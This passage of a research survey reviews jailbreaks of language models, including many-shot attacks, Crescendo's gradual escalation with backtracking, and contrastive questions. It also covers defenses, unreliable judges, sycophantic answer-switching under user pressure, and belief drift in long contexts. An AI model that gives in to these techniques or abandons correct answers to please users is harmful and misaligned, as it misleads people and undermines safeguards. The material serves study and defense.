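An attacker who wants dangerous information may not have similar information to use in the examples. The Anthropic team therefore tried examples on one subject and a final question on another. The attack failed when they asked about deception after examples drawn only from discrimination, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. Variety apparently helped the model pick up the general pattern of an assistant that answers anything, instead of a narrower one.

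The team varied the dialogue layout by swapping the labels for the user and the assistant, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes changed the height of the curve but left its slope about the same, and they seemed to make the attack slightly more effective. A filter that looks for one standard dialogue format would therefore miss versions that work at least as well.

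In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) obtained quite different results with newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used up to 128,000 tokens of context and 50 requests that models had refused when asked directly. As the context grew, success often peaked early, at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again close to the maximum length. Whether the context held many short examples or fewer long ones made less difference than its total length. Covering a wide range of topics did not consistently help.

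More surprisingly, in the Llama models, examples of an assistant answering harmless questions worked at least as well as examples of it answering harmful ones. Meaningless filler text and a single exchange repeated hundreds of times also worked. In the library's case, this would be like getting the assistant to recommend *The Salt Ledger* by first showing it hundreds of recommendations of books that anyone may borrow.

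The simple Bayesian account does not easily explain this, since a rule-keeper and a rule-breaker would both recommend a permitted book. Kim and colleagues propose that the models acquire a general tendency to respond, whatever the content. Another explanation is possible, because most of the prompts began with an instruction that encouraged the model to break its rules. When the researchers replaced it with a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, except near the maximum length. The long text may therefore have made the models worse at rejecting the instruction, without teaching them to comply.

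Training may also explain why harmful examples did no better than harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. When Kim and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version before its instruction training, harmful examples made it more vulnerable than harmless ones did, as expected. The instruction-trained version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. The training seems to have helped the model resist a recognizable kind of attack without making it reliable over long contexts in general.

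*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities by mixing harmless and harmful examples in one prompt. If the examples mainly teach a model the format of answering, the two kinds should be largely interchangeable. If they instead change what the model infers about harmful requests specifically, replacing harmful examples with harmless ones should weaken the attack. A filter that searches prompts for harmful examples would offer little protection if harmless ones had the same effect.

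### Training models to resist the examples

The Anthropic team first checked whether ordinary safety training was already solving the problem. As training progressed, harmful replies became less likely when the prompt had no examples, but the exponent did not fall. The team then trained a model on prompts with up to ten contrary examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The curve again moved up, and its slope stayed nearly the same. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies instead of giving it replies to imitate, had much the same effect. Anthropic concluded in its summary that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

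Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. These included attacks followed by an appropriate reply, ordinary conversations, and, to preserve in-context learning, number sequences for the model to continue.

Half of the attacks used the real markers that identify the speaker to the model. The other half used imitations, because an attacker has to invent substitutes when a service strips the real markers from users' messages (*input sanitization*).

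Fine-tuning made the slope much flatter and, on some tasks, removed the downward trend. With 48 examples of an insulting assistant, two language models acting as judges rated only 3% to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% after fine-tuning. On one set of harmful requests, the share rose from about 55% to 98%. Sanitization alone brought the original model to 99% or 100% on all three sets of harmful requests, but to only 27% to 46% on the insults task. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model failed to understand the invented markers. A more capable model might understand them and be easier to attack, which would fit the Anthropic team's results with altered labels.

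Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success with fine-tuning to the imitation markers, because training without them did not carry over to new kinds of attack. The length of the training prompts may also have mattered. The Anthropic team trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65, depending on the task, and tested on up to 48. Their flatter curve therefore covers only lengths within the training range, and it may not stay flat beyond that range.

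The fine-tuning may not hold against longer prompts. On one set of harmful requests, it reduced the slope but did not eliminate it, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would start to appear at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models with up to 128,000 tokens, so a prompt of the projected length would fit easily, though whether it would work still needs to be tested.

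The side effects of the fine-tuning were small. The model did as well as before on a task that required learning from examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Its average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a drop that could be due to chance. In long ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only about 20% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style, since the judges rarely found the replies inappropriate when they saw them one at a time.

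None of these experiments used a current frontier model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested several such models against jailbreaks in general. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds in more than 75% of attempts in at least one area of misuse. Random and expert-guided searches found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each had many. This suggests that some developers have made real progress since Claude 2.0, but the tests did not isolate the effect of contrary examples. The searches could also have missed universal jailbreaks outside the range of attacks they could reach.

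### Examples of refusal as a defense

If examples of compliance make a model more compliant, examples of refusal might make it more careful. Wei and colleagues tested this idea as the *in-context defense*. A developer begins every conversation with one or two example exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. The library could add a short dialogue in which a reader asks about a forbidden title and the assistant politely suggests something else.

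Adding one example of a refusal to the prompt greatly weakened some attacks. One of these attacks adds a string of odd-looking text developed on other models. It succeeded against Vicuna 60% of the time with no defense, 12% with one refusal in the prompt and 4% with two. Against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the defense reduced the success rate only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna, but from 20% to 2% on GPT-4.

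Wei and colleagues also let an attacker with full access to the model develop the string while the refusals were in place. This test is more demanding than the others because the attacker can adjust to the defense. Two refusals still reduced the success rate from 65% to 40%, averaged over three open models, but few developers would accept a rate of 40%.

The measured cost in accuracy was low. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Vicuna's average fell from 70.3 to 68.4 with one refusal and was 69.8 with two. GPT-4's average went up slightly, from 88.1 to 88.7 and then 89.4. MT-Bench scores showed no consistent loss either:

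| Refusals in the prompt | Vicuna, MT-Bench | GPT-4, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.68 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 6.78 | 9.17 |
| 2 | 6.59 | 9.24 |

The defense added no more than 2% to computing time. But neither benchmark focuses on harmless requests that sound harmful, which examples of refusal seem most likely to make a model wrongly refuse. The library's assistant could score well on general questions and still become reluctant to recommend any historical mystery. These scores are not enough to establish Wei and colleagues' claim that their defense avoids the false alarms associated with filters.

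Refusals were less effective when the prompt also contained contrary examples. In Vicuna, two refusals cut the success rate of a one-example attack from 8% to 1%, but that of a ten-example attack only from 87% to 56%. When the Anthropic team put 20 refusals before a prompt with 205 contrary examples, the success rate fell from 61% to 54%. A developer could add more refusals, but would have to guess how long the attack would be.

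Plain warnings worked far better in the same test. The team added a paragraph before the prompt telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse, and a short reminder after the prompt to answer only if that was consistent with its principles. The attack's success rate fell to 2%. The team did not measure whether the warnings made Claude refuse more harmless requests, and an attacker who knew about them might have been able to write examples to counteract them.

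The reminder may have worked partly because it came after the final question, while the 20 refusals came before all 205 contrary examples. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) supports this idea. It introduces SafeEnd, a defense that adds one fixed example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt, and reports that this substantially reduced attack success on both open models and models available only through an API, with little loss of usefulness. If position matters that much, the weak results for refusals at the start of a prompt may be due more to their placement than to a general weakness of refusals.

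### Requests for the opposite

A request for the opposite can be short, so a limit on the number of examples would not stop it. In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) studied a version they call contrastive questions. The attacker starts with a harmful request, devises a harmless one with the opposite aim, and combines the two so that the harmful content appears to be there for comparison. A reader at the library might ask how staff should steer people away from *The Salt Ledger* and, in the same prompt, request a persuasive recommendation of it as a contrast.

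In tests on six families of models, the method succeeded more often than the existing attacks it was compared with. It probably helps that a careful assistant would readily answer part of the request. The harmful part also has a plausible purpose.

Both proposed defenses have the model reason before it replies. In one, the model breaks the request into parts and works out what the user is trying to obtain. In the other, it reasons in reverse to evaluate a possible answer and rejects it if it is harmful. Both made the models more resistant. They suit this attack better than examples of refusal might, because the harm is in the answer, while the wording of the request can look responsible. For the library, the model would check whether its reply recommends *The Salt Ledger*, even as an example of what not to say.

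## Experiments with counterarguments and long discussions

A user who disputes an answer may be right, so a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily failing. If a library's AI assistant says that the building closes at six on Fridays and a reader objects that it closes at eight, the assistant should change its answer only if it was wrong.

A test of rebuttals needs two measures. The *abandonment rate* is the share of right answers that a model gives up after a challenge. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong answers that it replaces with right ones. A model that ignores every objection scores zero on both, while one that accepts whatever the user proposes can score 100% on both. Neither model distinguishes good objections from bad ones, and the gap between the two rates roughly measures that ability.

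### Counting changes of answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg et al., 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, using rebuttals at four escalating levels. The first contradicts the answer, the second claims expertise, the third gives a justification and the fourth cites an invented source. For example, if a model says that a library closes at six, a user might say that this is wrong, then that she works at the front desk, then that the Friday book group meets there until eight, and finally quote a notice that doesn't exist.

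The models showed what *SycEval* counts as sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%. These two figures add up to the total, so they are shares of all cases, not of the cases that began with a wrong or a right answer. If the models began with few right answers, they could have abandoned a large share of them even though such changes make up only 14.66% of all cases.

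Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that labeling any change of answer as sycophancy confuses justified changes with capitulation. Three quarters of the changes behind the 58% figure improved the answer, so that figure is a poor measure of harm. But a correction can still come from deference, if the model would have accepted a wrong answer just as readily.

### What makes a rebuttal persuasive

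In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured the two rates separately. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three Llama models, multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, logic and common sense. They picked questions on which another model had answered differently and used that model's answer as the user's rebuttal, with or without its reasoning. The tested model was right in about half of these cases. When it was wrong, the rebuttal always contained the right answer.

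The table below shows the averages across the eight models. In the first row, the model judged both answers side by side, with no user arguing for either.

| How the model met the other answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 |
| Formal rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 |
| Formal rebuttal with half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 18 |
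| Formal rebuttal with the answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 |
| "Are you sure?" plus the other answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22 |
| Casual remark on where the reasoning went wrong | 38.1% | 58.8% | 21 |
| "The answer should be" plus the other answer | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 |

Whatever the wording of the rebuttal, every model changed its answer less often when that answer had been right. But a casual assertion with no reason made the models abandon three quarters of their right answers. The formal rebuttal that gave just the answer contained the same information and had far less effect. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual, assertive language. It may also matter that the formal version included a request to weigh the answer against the model's own analysis, whereas "the answer should be C" could be read as an instruction about what to write.

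The quality of the reasoning had some influence. A separate model scored the reasoning in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, successful rebuttals scored 0.89 points better than the original answers, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.58 points worse. But the scores varied so much from case to case that quality alone would poorly predict which rebuttals succeed.

The side-by-side comparison is the more informative result. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80.3% of its right answers when a user argued against them, but only 43.4% when it judged the same two arguments together. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini gave way less to the user than as a judge. Models can apparently evaluate an argument better when no user is pressing it on them.

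Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the challenged answers are wrong. At the rates in the table, telling a model what the answer should be improves its accuracy only if it was right on fewer than about 55% of the disputed questions. If a user disputed every answer from a model that was right 90% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 31%. That figure is probably too low for easy questions, because Kim and Khashabi used only questions on which models disagreed.

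### The objection and the answer it proposes

Most of these rebuttals both objected to the model's answer and named another one. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the objection from the alternative answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages.

| User's second message | Right answers abandoned (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
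|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Says the answer is correct | 8 | 2 |
| Objects, with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer, with no objection | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| States the right answer, with no objection | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |

An objection with no alternative did mostly damage. The model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones, so it was changing its answers without knowing where to go. When the user named an answer, the model tended to follow it, true or false. Adding an objection made the right answer only slightly more effective and the wrong one much less so. (Most of the 15 right answers apparently lost in the last row are scoring errors.)

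Giving the right answer also corrected far more errors than re-asking in the other models Tran tested. In 12 selected combinations of model and question set, each with 200 questions, a message that objected and gave the right answer corrected between 48 and 116 errors per combination, while asking again corrected at most 11. Starting a fresh conversation repaired none of the 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after the first re-ask, whereas various ways of stating the right answer repaired 75% to 95% of them.

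Corrections of this kind need little reasoning. On two of the question sets, 70% to 91% of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B repeated the user's wording exactly. A high correction rate may therefore come from the same copying that leads a model to accept a false answer. Tran used mostly small models and short factual questions, and planned only part of the analysis in advance, so the pattern may differ in larger models or longer arguments. But *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also found that a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" work through different components of a model.

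### Claimed expertise and invented evidence

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested social pressure on a much larger scale. They paired each of 500 medical questions with a plausible false claim, which a physician checked. The supposed user was a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and offered no evidence, one invented article or invented guidelines from a fictitious organization. The false claim came either with the original question or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. In half of the conditions, the system prompt contained the verified answer. They ran five open models through all 48 combinations ten times for each question, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

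The models abandoned a right answer in 6.99% of the challenges, and they accepted the false claim in 2.53% of the trials where it came with the question. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first covers only questions the model had just answered correctly. In *SycEval*, rebuttals that came with the question led to more changes than later ones, but its totals include changes from wrong answers to right ones.

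Models were more likely to abandon a right answer when a false claim came from someone with supposed medical training. Compared with a layperson's claim, a physician's multiplied the odds by 2.62, a student's by 2.19 and a nurse's by only 1.23. Students had more influence than nurses, which suggests that the models were not responding simply to level of experience.

Invented guidelines raised the rate of false agreement from 1.99% to 3.08% when they came with the original question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when they were part of a later challenge. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered can give more attention to checking the evidence. Two models assessed the user or the user's evidence in 24.1% of the sentences in their written reasoning when the fake sources came later, compared with 18.2% when the sources came at the start. The team acknowledges that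 this reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

As an exception to the average, one invented article raised Qwen2.5 72B's abandonment rate from 7.91% to 12.55%. Fanous and colleagues also found that citations caused more abandonment than the other kinds of rebuttal they tested. They tested older models, however, and citations were the last of four escalating levels, so repeated pressure may have contributed.

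Lack of knowledge can't explain all the failures. Even with the verified answer in the system prompt, models abandoned their right answers in 6.30% of challenges, compared with 7.80% without it. The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of model. False claims succeeded in 16.6% of trials on epidemiology and risk factors, but in only 1.8% to 5.5% in the other categories. A single sycophancy score for a model therefore depends heavily on which questions the testers ask.

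GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, abandoned only 0.41% of its right answers. But every claim in the experiment was false, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also have rejected a true correction.

### When in training the habit appears

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, the late stage in which a model learns from choices between pairs of replies. People may prefer replies that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The study challenged each copy's answers to up to 1,000 mathematics and medical questions, using the four levels of rebuttal from *SycEval*, and measured how often the copy switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

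| Model | After pretraining | After instruction training | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models gave in most often when contradicted right after pretraining, before any training to be helpful or agreeable. Pretraining only trains a model to continue text, not specifically to keep its earlier answer, and a confident contradiction is good evidence that the text is about to change direction. Later training reduced the rate unevenly. In SmolLM3, an intermediate stage lowered it to 24.5%, then instruction training more than doubled it.

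Agreement with a user's opinions developed differently. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, it rose from about 72% after pretraining to between 92% and 94% in the final models. In two of the three models, most of the increase came before preference training. Abandoning facts and echoing opinions are therefore partly separate behaviors, and a method that reduces one may not reduce the other.

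These results weaken the usual explanation but don't rule it out. The models are small, and much of their instruction data came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so human preferences could have reached the small models indirectly.

### Drift during long discussions and reading

A model's views can also shift over a long session even when nobody is trying to get a forbidden answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task and then asked again. They also had the models choose between actions that implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. They use "belief" to mean only what the model says or does.

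In two of the tasks, a second model argued with the first for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In the other two, which covered policies such as gun control, the model read long political texts or did its own research online. Each pair of figures in the table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of chosen actions that changed.

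| Model | Debate | One-sided persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
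| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The largest changes came in the debates and persuasion, where the other model was trying to change the first one's position. Reading and research are closer to ordinary use, and their effects were smaller. Some of the smallest may be noise, since a model with no settled view could give different answers to the same question asked twice. The percentages also count a slight change near the midpoint the same as a complete reversal. Still, GPT-5's positions shifted considerably during debate, moving an average of 29 points against its initial view on a scale from 0 to 100.

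More text increased drift only in some cases. In tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions changed mostly early in ten rounds of persuasion, but the actions the models chose kept changing. The shift from conservative texts generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while any shift from progressive texts usually came early.

A developer can't detect all of this drift by asking the model for its opinion. After doing research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions. These questions have no reference answers, and someone who read a long book on a policy might reasonably change their mind. The drift is still a practical problem for users, who may not know what changed the model's position and may get different advice on the same question in a new conversation.

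### Holding firm without ignoring good arguments

In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, the abandonment rate was 59 points higher with the casual assertion than with the formal rebuttal that gave only the answer, and the correction rate was 61 points higher. The wording affected how readily the models gave way much more than it affected how well they distinguished good challenges from bad ones. If training a model to hold firm works the same way, each reduction in its abandonment rate will lower its correction rate by about as much.

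Side-by-side comparison may work better, since it produced the widest gap between the two rates. Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model open a new session and ask it to evaluate both answers. Some models also seem better than others at telling correct objections from incorrect ones. In Tran's experiment, Microsoft's Phi-4 corrected 50 of 200 answers when the user objected with the right answer, but abandoned only 8 when the user objected with a wrong one.

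Pulipaka and colleagues tried to score firmness and openness separately. They had a simulated user talk to each of eight models from 2026. Each side sent five messages, and the user adapted to the model's replies. A model fails their pressure rule if it drops a supported position just because the user insists. It fails their evidence rule if it keeps a position after the user gives good reason to change it. For example, the library assistant should hold firm if the reader just repeats that closing time is eight, but reconsider if she sends a photograph of the sign on the door.

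With an ordinary system prompt, sycophancy rates in conversations designed to test for it ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yielding to pressure was the most common failure. A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced the rate from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

No model broke the evidence rule under either prompt, so there was no sign that firmness had made them unresponsive to good arguments. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test may be too easy, and retraining a model could have stronger effects than a prompt.

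In conversations that tested whether the model recognized what the user was feeling or going through, the accuracy prompt raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested without making them colder, though the team had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

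## Tests by human and automated attackers over several turns

An attacker can write a block of counterexamples in advance, but gradual steering depends on the model's replies. Testing it therefore requires a person or program that reads each reply before writing the next message.

### How Crescendo proceeds

In Crescendo, a method that Microsoft researchers named in 2024, the user opens with a general question that is related to the target and that the model would answer for anybody. In each later message, the user asks for something slightly closer to the target. The user refers to the model's last reply rather than describing the target, for instance by asking for more detail on one item in a list or for the same material in another form. Near the end, the user can repeat a small adjustment until the text is right. In the library example, the reader could ask the assistant to move its bookkeeper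 story to a colder harbor and then to darken the ending, until the plot matched *The Salt Ledger*.

An attacker can continue after a refusal. Many chat services let users edit an earlier message, and the edited version replaces the original in the context. Russinovich and colleagues used this feature to reword requests the model had declined, a technique they call backtracking. Where a service had no such feature, they started a new chat. Backtracking also deletes the refusal from the context. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, each refusal is evidence for the well-behaved component, so deleting refusals removes much of what would otherwise slow the attacker down.

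The Microsoft team manually tried ten tasks on seven systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 3, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though in two of these a separate filter on the Gemini service reacted to the finished text. The successes weren't equally serious, because the tasks ranged from a profane rant to instructions for making an illegal drug. The team also chose the tasks itself and calls the results illustrative.

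### The automated version

In the automated version, GPT-4 plays the attacker. It receives the task, a description of the method with examples, a log of its earlier questions and summaries of the replies. Each conversation lasts up to ten rounds. When the target model refuses, the program removes the failed message from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's log, marked as refused. It can do this up to ten times. A second copy of GPT-4 scores each reply, and the attacker sees the score.

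The team ran the program ten times on each of 50 requests from AdvBench and compared it with four other attacks. The table shows the average success rate per run, followed by the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% / 98% | 82.6% / 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% / 76% | 33.0% / 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% / 86% | 35.4% / 88% |
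| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% / 82% | 42.4% / 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% / 22% | 24.0% / 24% |

The Contextual Interaction Attack also uses several turns, but it generates its questions before contacting the target. Its lower success rates are consistent with an advantage from adapting to the target's replies, although the two attacks also differ in other ways. The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking is less fair. The team had to cut the number of examples to 100 and take them from another collection, because Anthropic had not released its own.

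The two figures in each cell measure different things. A request that succeeds in 20% of runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The higher figure is more relevant to a persistent attacker, but with ten runs, a faulty judge also has ten chances to report a false success.

Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 was 16 to 34 percentage points. The paper's abstract divides that gap by Crescendo's own success rate and reports 29% to 61%. The fastest successful runs usually took fewer than five turns. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro are now old models, so these results mainly show how little protection early safety training gave against this method.

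### How researchers judge success

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that a person or program judges to have produced the forbidden output. Most studies use a language model as the judge because few teams can afford to have people read thousands of replies.

As a judge, GPT-4 sometimes concluded that a reply had completed the task but did not record a success, because the content broke GPT-4's safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues added another GPT-4 judge to read the explanation and reverse illogical verdicts, and they checked the highest-scoring replies themselves. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of attacks over several turns, likewise suggests that judges' safety training may interfere with their verdicts.

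Researchers measure a judge's errors by its *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and its *recall*, the share of harmful replies that it flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. For every 100 harmful replies, the classifier would therefore flag about 117 replies, including some harmless ones, while the chat models would flag between 7 and 80.

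A reply that isn't a refusal often still gives the attacker nothing useful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges, partly on 330 replies that GPT-4o mini had given to eight attacks, including Crescendo. None was an explicit refusal, but human labelers counted only 73 as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test, had a precision of 64.7%. By Mu's figures, it flagged about 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Using this judge would have given an attack success rate of 26% instead of 22%. The two rates are close only because its errors mostly canceled out, and the errors might not cancel out in a comparison between two attacks or two models.

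Scoring a conversation over several turns also gives the judge more chances to record a false success. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, follows a common rule in its experiments by counting an attack as successful if any reply within the turn limit scores at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies, roughly the rate of the best judge in Mu's test. If its errors are independent, a harmless ten-turn conversation has a 34% chance of counting as a success, and ten such conversations have a 98% chance of producing at least one false success. Real judges rarely flag outright refusals and tend to repeat the same errors, so the actual inflation is smaller. But comparisons of single prompts with conversations will still tend to exaggerate the effect of extra turns unless researchers check the successes.

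Several studies have tried stricter checks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) counted a success only when three judges agreed. Success rates fell most for attacks whose developers had used lenient judges, and fell less for Crescendo. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a quick scorer to flag successes during the attack, then required at least four of five judges to confirm each one. The judges confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged successes for PAIR against Opus 4.8, but 93.8% for a different attack against Fable 5.1. Because the effect of stricter checks varies so much, researchers can't correct older results by subtracting a standard amount.

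Panels of judges may not solve the problem either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels and found that they performed close to chance, and that agreement among them did not reliably mean they were right. Judges probably do better in ordinary use, because people labeled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The study also included no multi-turn attacks. Still, its findings are a good reason to distrust small differences between published success rates. On *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same two models.

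### Human attackers against defended models

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced human attackers to test four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defense. The attackers used a chat window and could not see the model's internals or edit its replies. Most of the researchers were at Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially.

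One person had up to 30 minutes to attack the model with each of 240 HarmBench requests. If the attack only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another attacker tried. An attack counted as a success only if it passed human review and then a GPT-4o judge. The table compares the human results with six automated attacks that used single prompts.

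| Defense | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

RR, LAT and CYGNET had looked strong, or even perfect, against single prompts. DERTA's result is less surprising because it had not looked strong against them. The automated results for CYGNET come from a paper by its developers, who may have used a different system prompt.

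The automated tests also made CYGNET look safer than RR, but human attackers broke CYGNET more often. A developer who chose between the two defenses based on the automated results would have picked the one that was weaker against people.

This experiment can't separate the effect of several turns from the effect of human skill. People could invent new wording, and up to three of them worked on each request. About 92% of their successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but nobody asked them to try with only one. Not all of the attacks used gradual steering. Some attackers used a series of harmless-looking requests, much as in Crescendo, while others hid the harmful request among symbols or presented it as fiction. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison.

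The human attackers' success rates may also be underestimates for other reasons. The GPT-4o judge rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that human reviewers had approved. The attackers also had to cover 240 different requests, and their successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Someone with a single aim could spend far longer on it.

After removing sensitive material, the team published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 user messages, or about five per conversation. Some attackers also described how they worked. With RR, one found that a single nonsense reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to restart or branch off from an earlier point, which resembles Crescendo's backtracking.

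### Fifteen closed models on single prompts and over several turns

Those defenses protected a small open model. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Both researchers work at Cisco, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products. Its announcement links the findings to one of them, Cisco AI Defense.

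The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Several turns | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34 |
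| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −35 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26 |

The five Claude models each complied with 2% to 4% of the single prompts and 11% to 16% of the multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova models complied with a smaller share of the multi-turn attacks than of the single prompts. Nova 2 Lite complied with more single prompts than Gemini 3 Pro did, but it had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models.

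Unlike the Crescendo tests, Conley and Chang count individual attacks, and their 1,456 conversations averaged almost five attacks each. Their rates therefore don't measure how often an attacker eventually succeeded in a conversation. Attacks within the same conversation probably aren't independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the stated margins of error.

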